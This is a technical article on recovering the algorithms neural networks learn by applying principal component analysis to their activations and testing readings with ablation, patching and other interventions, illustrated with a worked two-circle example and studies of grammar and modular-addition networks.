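# Recovering learned algorithms from principal components of neural network activations

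## Activations, principal components and what it means to recover an algorithm

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of points with many coordinates spreads out most. The earliest papers on it are by Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933). Researchers now apply it to the activations of trained neural networks, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. When plotted along two or three of these directions, the activations often form a recognisable shape, such as a circle, a helix or a straight line, which researchers treat as a clue to the procedure the network uses to solve its task.

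Researchers need clues to the procedure a network uses because nobody wrote it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training data. Training then adjusts the weights, the numerical settings that determine the output, until the answers are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. It contrasts this with behavioural study, which examines only pairs of inputs and outputs.

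### Layers, activations and embeddings

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear rule (setting negative sums to zero, for instance) and passes the result to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation for that input. If the list has $d$ numbers, the activation is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points.

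A network represents each word or other symbol it can receive as a vector of numbers, called the symbol's embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights, so their arrangement is also learned, and they can form a circle or a line before any later layer processes them.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer produces one activation per token. Each layer adds to a running vector:

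$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's vector on its own. Each activation is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. A 20-token sentence in a 12-layer transformer produces 240 activations, and anyone running PCA has to choose which to use.

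### One function, several algorithms

A function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a series of steps for computing the output from the input, and different algorithms can compute the same function. To add 27 and 15, a shopkeeper may write the numbers in columns, add 7 and 5, carry the one, and add the tens to get 42. A child may start at 27 and count up fifteen times. Both methods compute the same function, so we can't tell which one someone used from correct answers alone.

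The intermediate steps do differ. The column method needs a carry digit and takes about as many steps as the numbers have digits, while counting passes through 28, 29, 30 and so on, and takes fifteen steps. Erasing the carry makes the shopkeeper answer 32, whereas making the child skip one count changes the answer to 41. Someone who can interfere with the intermediate steps, and not only look at the answers, can therefore find out which method is in use.

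The neuroscientist David Marr made this distinction central to the study of the brain. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) separated the nature of a computation from the algorithms that implement it, and both from the mechanisms and hardware. His later and better-known scheme has computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of notes from the University of Edinburgh, summarises his example of a cash register. The theory of addition is at the computational level, the procedure of adding the lowest digits first and carrying is at the algorithmic level, and the wires and transistors are at the implementational level.

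Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. They place the analysis of representational geometry, which includes PCA plots, at the level of implementation. On that view, a circle in activation space shows how a network stores something, and identifying the algorithm takes a further inference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether different networks reach the same solution to comparisons that mix levels of abstraction. Two networks can have different circuits and still fit the same more abstract description.

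Recovering an algorithm requires a candidate algorithm as well as a correct account of what the network computes. The candidate must be a step-by-step procedure, stated precisely enough to predict what the network will output when someone changes its activations partway through.

### Computing the components

To compute the principal components, we first run the trained network, with its weights frozen, on $N$ inputs and record the activation at one layer for each. These activations are the rows of an $N \times d$ matrix $H$. We then subtract the mean of the rows, $\mu$, from every row to get the centred matrix $H_c$. Without centring, the direction from the origin to the mean could dominate the result, even though it does not distinguish one input from another.

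The first principal component, PC1, is the direction $v$ of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most. In symbols, it maximises $v^\top S v$, where $S = H_c^\top H_c/(N-1)$ is the covariance matrix. Calculus turns this into the condition $Sv = \lambda v$, so $v$ is an eigenvector of $S$ and $\lambda$ is the variance along it. PC2 solves the same problem among directions at right angles to PC1, PC3 among directions at right angles to both, and so on. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis*, a standard review, one factorisation delivers all of them together. It is the singular value decomposition:

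$$H_c = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in order. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, and the variance along $v_i$ is $\sigma_i^2/(N-1)$. To project onto the first $k$ components, keep only the first $k$ columns of $V$, call them $V_k$, and multiply:

$$Z = H_c V_k$$

Each row of $Z$ gives one input's $k$ coordinates, its scores, and these are the points on a PCA plot. The same columns also give the version of an activation $h$ that keeps only those components and sets the rest to their mean:

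$$\hat h = \mu + V_k V_k^\top (h - \mu)$$

No other $k$-dimensional subspace brings the centred points and their projections closer together in total squared distance. The share of the variance that the first $k$ components explain is

$$\text{explained variance} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}$$

(with zeros for any missing singular values if there are fewer inputs than dimensions).

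Jolliffe and Cadima report that $k$ is commonly chosen so that the first $k$ components explain 70% of the variance, a cut-off they call subjective. People who want to plot the data usually keep two or three components, whatever percentage of the variance these explain.

Their review also has a good example of how to read a component. Nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth give 88 points in nine dimensions. PC1, which explains 78.8% of the variance, weights all nine measurements with the same sign, so it amounts to overall size. PC2, which explains 16.7%, contrasts the three measures of length with the six of height and width, so it describes an aspect of shape. PCA supplied the weights, but people interpreted them as size and shape, as they also have to do when the rows are activations.

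Some features of PCA's output come from the method itself. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so a plot may appear mirrored in different software. PCA also makes the components perpendicular, even though, as Barez and colleagues point out, the features that a network represents may correlate or partly overlap.

### Two circles in four dimensions

A small artificial case makes the formulas concrete. Suppose a layer has four units and can receive five inputs, $n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$. Give each input an angle $t = 2\pi n/5$, a fifth of a full turn per step, and let its activation be

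$$(2\cos t,\; 2\sin t,\; \cos 2t,\; \sin 2t)$$

The matrix $H$ then looks like this:

| Input $n$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.90 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −1.62 | 1.18 | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 3 | −1.62 | −1.18 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −1.90 | −0.81 | −0.59 |

Every column has mean zero, so $H_c = H$. The columns are also orthogonal, so the four units themselves can serve as the principal components. The squared singular values are the columns' sums of squares, 10, 10, 2.5 and 2.5, which total 25. The variance shares are therefore 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the first two components account for 80% of the variance.

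In the plane of PCs 1 and 2, the inputs lie on a circle of radius 2, spaced 72 degrees apart in counting order, so they form the corners of a regular pentagon. In the plane of PCs 3 and 4, they lie on a circle of radius 1, and each step in counting order advances the angle by 144 degrees, so connecting them in that order makes a five-pointed star. Each circle is a Fourier mode, a pair of cosine and sine patterns with the same frequency, which is 1 for the large circle and 2 for the small one.

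PCs 1 and 2 have equal variance, so PCA determines the plane they span but not the directions of the axes within it. Any direction of the form $\cos\varphi \, v_1 + \sin\varphi \, v_2$ also carries 40% of the variance, and software may return any perpendicular pair of them. In real activations, small irregularities make the two variances slightly unequal, which fixes the axes, but a second sample of inputs may give different ones. It is therefore safe to report that the five inputs lie on a circle in the plane of the first two components, but not that PC1 is the cosine.

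The choice of which components to plot also matters. If PC1 happens to point along unit 1 and PC3 along unit 3, plotting one against the other puts the inputs on the parabola $y = x^2/2 - 1$, with inputs 1 and 4 at one point and inputs 2 and 3 at another. The parabola is an artifact of plotting only one coordinate from each of the two circles.

We also can't tell from the 80% figure what later layers do with the activations. A 70% cut-off would discard the small circle, but all five inputs are distinct there too, so a later layer could use that circle alone. Networks do sometimes compute with low-variance directions.

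### Choices that change the picture

The two-circle example took $H$ as given. With a real network, the analyst has to assemble $H$, and the choices made in assembling it can change the principal components almost completely.

One decision is which layer to take activations from. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much variance PC1 explains at each stage of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The share was 5% at the embeddings, 59% at layer 2, 93% at layer 4 and 6% after the final normalisation step. In untrained copies of the model it never rose much above 5%, so the concentration is a result of training.

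They attribute this to unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first, known as massive activations. Adding a sixth activation at $(0, 0, 20, 0)$, far from the other five, reproduces the effect in the two-circle example. PC1 then points toward the new activation and accounts for 94% of the variance, while the large circle moves to PCs 2 and 3, with under 3% each. A plot of the first two components would show one distant point and the other five in a narrow strip.

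The choice of token positions can also change the results greatly, depending on the model. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token of each text reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The same exclusion had little effect on Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1's share stayed above 99%, or on Pythia-160M, where it fell from 92% to 88%.

The choice of inputs affects the result in the same way, and a very small part of the data can change it greatly. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations more than five times as long as the median, and PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Ordinary selection also matters, because PCA can find only what varies among the chosen inputs. With only inputs 1 and 4 from the two-circle layer, all the variance lies along a single line and neither circle appears.

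Finally, the analyst may rescale the data. Jolliffe and Cadima note that it is common to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes sense when the coordinates have different units, but they warn that the resulting components differ from the unscaled ones and are not directly related to them. Rescaling made little difference in their teeth data, where the first two components held 95.5% of the variance before and 93.7% after. In the two-circle layer, however, it would make all four shares 25%. Every direction would then have the same variance, so PCA would no longer pick out even the plane of the large circle. Dividing each activation by its own length instead would leave the directions and shares in that layer unchanged, because all five activations have the same length, $\sqrt 5$.

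Some researchers check the effects of these choices. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fits PCA separately at layers 0, 12, 18 and 33 of a language model. At layer 12, it also correlates PC1 with the length of the activation and repeats the analysis on vectors of length 1. The paper uses the two leading components only for visualisation. A claim about an algorithm needs stronger evidence, and a figure that appears under only one combination of layer, tokens, inputs and scale is weak support for it.

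### Elman's study of grammar

The practice of reading a network's computation from its principal components goes back to a study of grammar, Elman's *Distributed representations, simple recurrent networks, and grammatical structure* (1991). Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could represent the structure of a sentence, in which phrases sit inside other phrases. In response, Elman trained a network on sentences with nested phrases and examined its activations. He had already used PCA on a network in a 1989 technical report.

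The network had to predict the next word in sentences generated by an artificial grammar with a lexicon of 23 items. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. Some verbs required a direct object, some allowed one and some excluded it. Nouns could take relative clauses, which could contain further relative clauses. Elman coded each word as 26 bits with a single 1, so nothing in the code marked "boy" as a noun or "boys" as its plural. In a sentence such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network had to predict a plural verb after "chases", although the nearest noun and verb were singular.

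Elman used a simple recurrent network, which receives one word at a time. Its main hidden layer had 70 units, and at each step this layer took in the current word together with a copy of its own previous activation:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden activation. Elman did not specify what the hidden units should retain, so any memory of earlier words had to develop because it helped prediction. He trained the network in four phases of 10,000 sentences, raising the share of sentences with relative clauses from none to 75%. In pilot work, networks that received the full mixture from the start had failed to learn. On new sentences, the mean cosine between the network's predictions and the actual probabilities of the possible next words was 0.852, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

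To find out how, Elman passed the training set through the frozen network, saved the hidden activations, and computed the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. He used these eigenvectors as new axes because seventy dimensions are too many to view and the distinctions of interest need not line up with single units. He then traced the hidden activation's path through the new coordinates from word to word.

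PC2 marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. The paths for "boys hear boys" and "boy hears boys" differed at the first word and came together after the main verb, when number no longer mattered. With a relative clause, as in "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural version, the paths stayed apart through the clause and converged only at the main verb, as one would expect of a memory for number. PCs 1 and 3 together separated the three types of verb from one another and subject nouns from object nouns.

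To examine embedded clauses, Elman plotted PC1 against PC11. A main clause traced a characteristic path in this plot, and a relative clause traced a similar path, shifted to one side. A clause inside that relative clause was shifted again, so position encoded depth of embedding, though the pattern degraded after about three levels. Ten components had more variance than PC11, so an analysis limited to the usual two or three would have missed the clearest evidence on the question he had set out to answer.

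Elman noted that PCA is linear, while later layers may combine the components nonlinearly, so the plots may give an incomplete picture of the computation. He also found that the hidden activations differed between the two relative clauses in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", even though the network does not need to distinguish them to predict correctly. A PCA plot can therefore show information that has no bearing on the output.

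His account of the process was a comparison with a combination lock. Each word moves the network into a new state, and its effect depends on the state before. This is a helpful image, but too loose to predict the output after a specific change to the hidden activations, and Elman did not make such changes. Later work adds that test, and the method in its full form has four steps. Suppose the two-circle layer belongs to a network that adds 1 to $n$ and wraps round from 4 to 0, as a clock wraps round after 12:

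1. Project the activations onto the first few components. Here two components give a plane with 80% of the variance.
2. Read the shape, including the order of the inputs along it. The five inputs lie on a circle in counting order, 72 degrees apart.
3. State a candidate algorithm. The layer represents $n$ as an angle on the large circle, and later layers turn that angle by 72 degrees and convert the result into the answer.
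4. Perturb the activations and run the network on. Turn the point on the large circle by 72 degrees and leave the small circle alone. If the candidate is right, the answer moves up by one, again wrapping round after 4. If the answer stays the same, the network may be taking $n$ from the small circle, which the plot left out.

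## Testing a reading by changing the activations

The candidate algorithm for the two-circle layer was that the layer represents $n$ as an angle on the large circle, which later layers turn by 72 degrees to get $n+1$. Suppose, however, that training has produced an output that reads only the small circle. For each possible answer $m$ from 0 to 4, the network computes a score

$$s_m = h_3\cos\frac{4\pi(m-1)}{5} + h_4\sin\frac{4\pi(m-1)}{5}$$

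and outputs the answer with the highest score. Here $h_3$ and $h_4$ are the activations of units 3 and 4. For input $n$ the score works out as $\cos(4\pi(n+1-m)/5)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $m = n+1$, wrapping round after 4. The network gets every answer right, and the candidate is wrong.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical standard for calling a pattern of activity a representation. We must be able to reliably decode the information from the pattern, and changing the pattern must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. We can decode $n$ from either circle, so only the second requirement distinguishes them.

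We check that requirement by running the network up to the chosen layer, replacing the activation $h$ with an altered vector, and running the remaining layers on that vector. The procedures differ only in how they alter $h$. Let the columns of the matrix $P$ be the unit-length components under test. Then $PP^\top(h-\mu)$ is the part of the centred activation that lies in the subspace they span.

### Keeping and removing components

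Truncation uses the reduced activation from the previous section, which keeps only the chosen components, usually the first $k$:

$$h_{\text{keep}} = \mu + PP^\top(h-\mu)$$

For every test input, we replace the activations with their projection onto the first $k$ principal components and measure accuracy or error. If the network still performs well, those components are sufficient. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, did this with networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, plotting the error against $k$ at several layers. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the performance, which they took as evidence that the components are meaningful. The result is evidence that those components contain the needed information, but some of them may be unused, and the test can't distinguish between algorithms that could use the same information.

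Ablation does the reverse, setting the chosen components to their mean and leaving everything else alone:

$$h_{\text{cut}} = h - PP^\top(h-\mu)$$

If performance falls to near chance, the subspace is necessary. In the two-circle network, keeping one plane is the same as removing the other, so one table covers both tests:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 5 of 5 |
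| PCs 1 and 2 | 80% | 1 of 5 |
| PCs 3 and 4 | 20% | 5 of 5 |

If only PCs 1 and 2 are kept, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are zero for every input, so all five scores tie at zero. However the tie is broken, the network is right for one input in five. Removing PCs 1 and 2 instead leaves the scores unchanged. The plane of the small circle, PCs 3 and 4, is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the network's performance. The plane of PCs 1 and 2 is neither, although it has four times the variance.

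We removed whole planes, which matters because the effect of removing only one component of a pair such as PCs 3 and 4 depends partly on which directions the software happens to return. If PC3 points along unit 3, removing it alone leaves inputs 2 and 3 right, inputs 1 and 4 wrong, and input 0 in a tie. If it points along unit 4, only input 0 stays right, two inputs go wrong and two tie. PCA could return either version, as with PCs 1 and 2.

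Both procedures locate information without identifying the steps that use it. For example, a lookup table with five entries, one for each point on the small circle, would produce the same results as an output that works with angles.

### Moving and swapping coordinates

A candidate algorithm earns more support if it predicts which wrong answer the network will give. To turn the points in a plane of two components, use

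$$h' = h + P(R-I)P^\top(h-\mu)$$

where $R$ is a 2 × 2 rotation matrix and $I$ the identity. Turning the large circle by 72 degrees leaves all five answers as they were, which refutes the original candidate. A revised candidate has the layer represent $n$ as an angle of $144n$ degrees on the small circle. It predicts that a turn of 144 degrees there raises the answer by one, and that a turn of 72 degrees raises it by three, because three steps of 144 degrees make one full turn plus 72. Both predictions hold. Even so, each of these turns carries every point exactly onto another input's point, so the lookup table passes again.

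Swapping takes the new coordinates from a second input. We run a source input and a base input, then give the base activation the source's coordinates in the chosen subspace:

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

This is called activation patching or an interchange intervention, and the measurement is how far the output moves toward the source's answer. If $P$ spans the whole space, the entire activation changes hands. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this whole-state patch as the reference for every smaller one, since nobody has to choose or train a direction for it. They prove that the effect of a patch is, to first order,

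$$e(P) \approx w^\top PP^\top(h_s-h_b)$$

where $w$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. The effects of perpendicular parts therefore add up, approximately, to the effect of the whole.

In the two-circle network, the scores are linear in the activations, so the effects of patching each circle separately add up exactly to the effect of patching both. Patching the activations from input 1 into the run on input 0 raises the score of answer 2 relative to answer 1 by 3.62. Patching only the small circle also raises it by 3.62, and patching only the large one doesn't change it.

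### Mapping a plane and deforming a curve

The plot of a layer shows five points and a lot of empty space. Latent space topography, as Kitouni and colleagues call it, fills in the space. We lay a grid over the plane of two components, convert each grid point $(a,b)$ back into a full activation,

$$h(a,b) = \mu + a\,v_i + b\,v_j$$

run the rest of the network, and colour the point by the output. Kitouni and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that learned modular addition, the subject of the next section.

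For PCs 3 and 4 of the two-circle network, the map has five equal wedges that meet at the centre and give the answers 1, 4, 2, 0 and 3 in anticlockwise order. For PCs 1 and 2, the map is a single colour. A map also shows the borders between answers, which a candidate algorithm should predict too. Here they lie 36 degrees to either side of each point. However, each map shows only a slice with the other components at their mean, and the same plane might look different if those components had other values.

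When the points seem to follow a curve, we can fit an equation to them and change its parameters one by one. For a helix, Kitouni and colleagues use

$$r(t) = R\,[\cos(2\pi f t+\phi)\,u + \sin(2\pi f t+\phi)\,v] + L\,a\,t + r_0$$

with radius $R$, frequency $f$, phase $\phi$, axis direction $a$, length $L$ and origin $r_0$; $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular to the axis and to each other. If $r'$ is the curve after the change and $P$ holds the three plotted components, each activation becomes

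$$h' = h + P\,(r'(t) - r(t))$$

which leaves in place whatever the fit missed. They deformed the helix in their nuclear networks in this way and compared the predictions before and after.

The small circle is the flat case, with $R=1$, $f=2/5$ and $t=n$. Halving the radius changes no answers, so the choice of answer does not depend on the radius. Changing the frequency to $1/5$ changes the answers for inputs 0 to 4 to 1, 4, 2, 0 and 3, as the revised candidate predicts. Deforming the shape can thus show what one of its features does, whereas ablation can only show that the shape as a whole matters.

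### The *Transformer Dynamics* experiment

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tried a grid of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They ran the model on texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the last token's activation before the attention step and before the MLP step in each layer, which gives 64 half-layers. They then fitted one PCA to the activations from all the half-layers.

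They intervened on a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation entering the attention step with a point from a grid, typically 10 × 10, in the plane of PCs 1 and 2, converted back to 4,096 dimensions. They called this teleporting. They then compared the activation's path through the same plane over the next 12 half-layers with its path without the intervention.

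Paths that started from grid points at layer 0 varied widely and often ended far from the normal path. The scatter was even greater at layer 31. After teleporting at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths returned closer to normal. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model has developed "stable computational channels" and may correct its own errors.

The pattern across layers has more mundane explanations. At layer 31, hardly any layers remain in which a path could return. At layer 0, the paper's measurements show that activations are small, so a jump of a given length is proportionally much larger than at layer 15. The paper also describes the self-correction as strongest in the lower layers, which is hard to reconcile with the result at layer 0.

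The experiment is even weaker evidence about an algorithm. It has no task with a right answer and no candidate algorithm whose predictions could fail. Each grid point replaces 4,094 of the 4,096 components with an average over all texts and layers, which removes nearly all the activation's information about the prompt. Even if the path comes back in two dimensions, the other components may not have recovered, and the model's next word would have been a better indication. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that teleporting may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest swapping in activations from other inputs.

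Language models' outputs also often seem insensitive to small changes in activations, whatever the models are computing. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, turned real GPT-2 activations toward random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn at random had no such plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes similar regions in OLMo-7B, which are absent before training and become sharper during it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six more models. A small change with no effect is therefore weak evidence about a candidate reading, because the activation may still be on its plateau.

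### Activations the network never produces

Larger moves can create activations that no input would produce, and the network's response to them may be unrelated to how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the point $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt2$ from its centre. They extend the proof to every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

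On the small circle, which has radius 1, input 0 lies at $(1, 0)$ and input 2 at $(0.31, -0.95)$. Taking PC3 from input 0 and PC4 from input 2 gives $(1, -0.95)$, at distance 1.38 from the centre. The network answers 3, as it does for input 2, so the answer does not show that the activation is unnatural.

Such departures are harmless to a claim about the output if they lie in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case. A small network sorts inputs into classes A and B using three hidden units, the third of which is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the network classify it as A, as intended. For one of the two B inputs, however, the classification changes only because the third unit becomes active. If we first move the altered activation to the nearest point between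 natural A activations, the third unit becomes inactive again and the classification no longer changes.

They also measured three common methods, including trained interchange interventions, and found that each pushed activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary sampling variation would. They do not conclude that results from these methods are wrong, but they advise reporting the divergence and repeating the intervention in different contexts, because a change that looks harmless in one context can alter the output in another.

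### Patches that work through dormant pathways

A swap between two real inputs can also go wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Only unit 3 carries the input through to the output.

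We now patch from $x'=5$ into $x=1$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out unit 3. This spreads the inputs' difference in unit 1 over units 1 and 2, so the hidden layer becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched the true signal.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John then gives something to Mary. The sentence stops just before the final "Mary", which the model should predict. Sentence pairs differed only in which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. With it they found one direction in the MLP activations of layer 8 and another in the running vector after that layer. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference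 for the right name. A value above 100% means the preference reverses on average.

| Location | Trained direction | Only the part later weights can use | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running vector after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction in the running vector keeps its effect under both checks, and they accept it as faithful.

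Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part. In the copying network, they remove that part from the faithful direction, that of unit 3, and the patch from 5 into 1 then yields only 1.8. This result depends on patching along the remaining vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then the full 5. (Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap.) The illusory direction also gives 5 under that rule, because the output depends on the hidden layer only through the direction $(0,2,1)$. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the check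 works.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP patch flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that the patch shifted the model's preference by almost half, which is a lot for one component because several components often share a signal. Makelov and colleagues also report the effect for factual recall, but they trained each direction there on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to reproduce the one answer it was trained on.

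Tanyel and Ayvaz's whole-state reference, which compares the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation, lets us judge these numbers without settling what counts as an illusion. For example, if the activation changes by $(1,0)$ between two inputs and the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching along the diagonal has an effect of one half, because it changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. By this standard, the MLP direction is clearly suspect, since patching it has an effect of 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole activation. Even the accepted direction has an effect 17 points larger than that of its whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that these larger effects come largely from training objectives that reward a bigger effect, so they aren't evidence of a cleaner result.

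Patching along principal components partly avoids the problem of activating dormant directions. A dormant direction does not vary across inputs, so it is perpendicular to every component that has any variance, and swapping coordinates along those components cannot activate it. In the copying network, PC1 is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, and patching along it is the same as patching the whole layer. In real networks, directions are only approximately dormant, so the protection is imperfect. It also fails for nonlinear units like the third one in Grant and colleagues' example, which an unusual combination of individually ordinary coordinates can switch on.

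### Mechanisms that hide one another

Ablation can miss a mechanism that has a substitute. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier work by McGrath and colleagues on components of language models that are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component. Plain redundancy has the same effect. Suppose the output of the two-circle network adds matching scores from the large circle:

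$$s_m' = s_m + h_1\cos\frac{2\pi(m-1)}{5} + h_2\sin\frac{2\pi(m-1)}{5}$$

Either plane is now sufficient on its own, so someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither. Only removing both would reduce accuracy to chance.

Strong interventions can also hide a second mechanism. If we turn the large circle by 72 degrees in this version, the old answer still scores higher than the next one up, 1.62 to 1.19. If we also double the circle's radius, the scores become 2.24 and 3.19 respectively, and every answer rises by one. If we tried only the stronger intervention, we might conclude that the large circle alone determines the answer. Trying a range of strengths shows that the two circles compete.

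### Controls

The effect of a change to the activations should be compared with the effect of an arbitrary change of the same kind. Random subspaces of equal size are a weak control in a large network because they hold so little of the variance. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space holds $k/d$ of it on average, which is about 0.05% for a plane in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Removing so little will rarely matter, so almost any leading component will look important by comparison.

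The control should therefore match the variance as well. Heimersheim found that directions drawn uniformly at random affected GPT-2 much less than random directions with the mean and covariance of real activations, and used the latter as the baseline. According to a note added in September 2024, a better baseline might largely explain Heimersheim's finding that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to moves toward other real activations.

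Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim build a stricter control from real activations. They average 30 differences between randomly paired inputs, which gives a direction with realistic covariance but no shared meaning. They also keep the activation's length fixed, by turning it through an angle $\alpha$ toward the direction $d$:

$$h(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; h + \sin\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

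Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $h$. Principal components of ordinary text, used as a further control, behaved like random directions. The models were no more sensitive to a push along one component than to an equivalent push along a mixture of two. They were more sensitive to pushes along directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", than to equivalent pushes along mixtures of those directions.

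Taking replacement values from real inputs also helps, as long as we swap whole planes rather than single coordinates. On a map, we should mark the real activations and rely only on the colours near them. We should also check the size of the move. In the two-circle network with its original output, turning the large circle by 72 degrees moves each activation a distance of 2.35 and changes no answers, while turning the small circle by 144 degrees moves each activation only 1.90 and changes all five. A larger move therefore can't explain why turning the small circle has more effect.

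## Circles in networks that learn modular addition

The two-circle network is artificial, but networks that learn modular addition develop similar circles. To add two whole numbers modulo $p$, we add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. Hours on a clock add this way, with $p=12$. Only $p^2$ input pairs are possible, so researchers can train a network on some pairs, test it on the others, and record its activations for all of them.

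The task became popular because of grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. Small transformers soon got all the training pairs right, while their accuracy on the test pairs stayed near chance. Test accuracy rose only much later, often abruptly. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) defines grokking as accuracy passing 90% on both sets within 100,000 training steps, with the test set passing at least 1,000 steps after the training set. The network's answers to the training pairs are the same before and after the jump, so the way it computes them must change.

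### The circle and the slices

Liu and colleagues trained a transformer with $p=53$ and applied PCA to its 53 embeddings, each a list of 256 numbers, at several stages of training. When the network had only memorised the training pairs, the first two components showed no pattern. By the time it answered the test pairs correctly, the embeddings formed a circle. The variance had spread over more components during the plateau, but was now concentrated in a few. Liu and colleagues caution that no projection is certain to reveal structure, so the early plots do not prove that there was none. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the final components, some of the structure was already there.

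An algorithm was first recovered from a smaller network with $p=11$. Its embeddings had only two coordinates, so they could be plotted without PCA. The network added the two input embeddings and passed the result to an MLP. Liu and colleagues trained the MLP on the midpoints $(E_a+E_b)/2$, where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings of the inputs $a$ and $b$, and then mapped its answers across the plane. The embeddings lay on a circle, and the map consisted of slices that met at the centre.

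Kitouni and colleagues use this map to illustrate latent space topography. They infer from it that the network averages the two embeddings and looks up the slice that contains the midpoint, and they say that this fully explains the network's solution. This algorithm describes that network well, but only the circle and the slices came from training. The architecture already required adding or averaging the embeddings, because the MLP receives only their combination.

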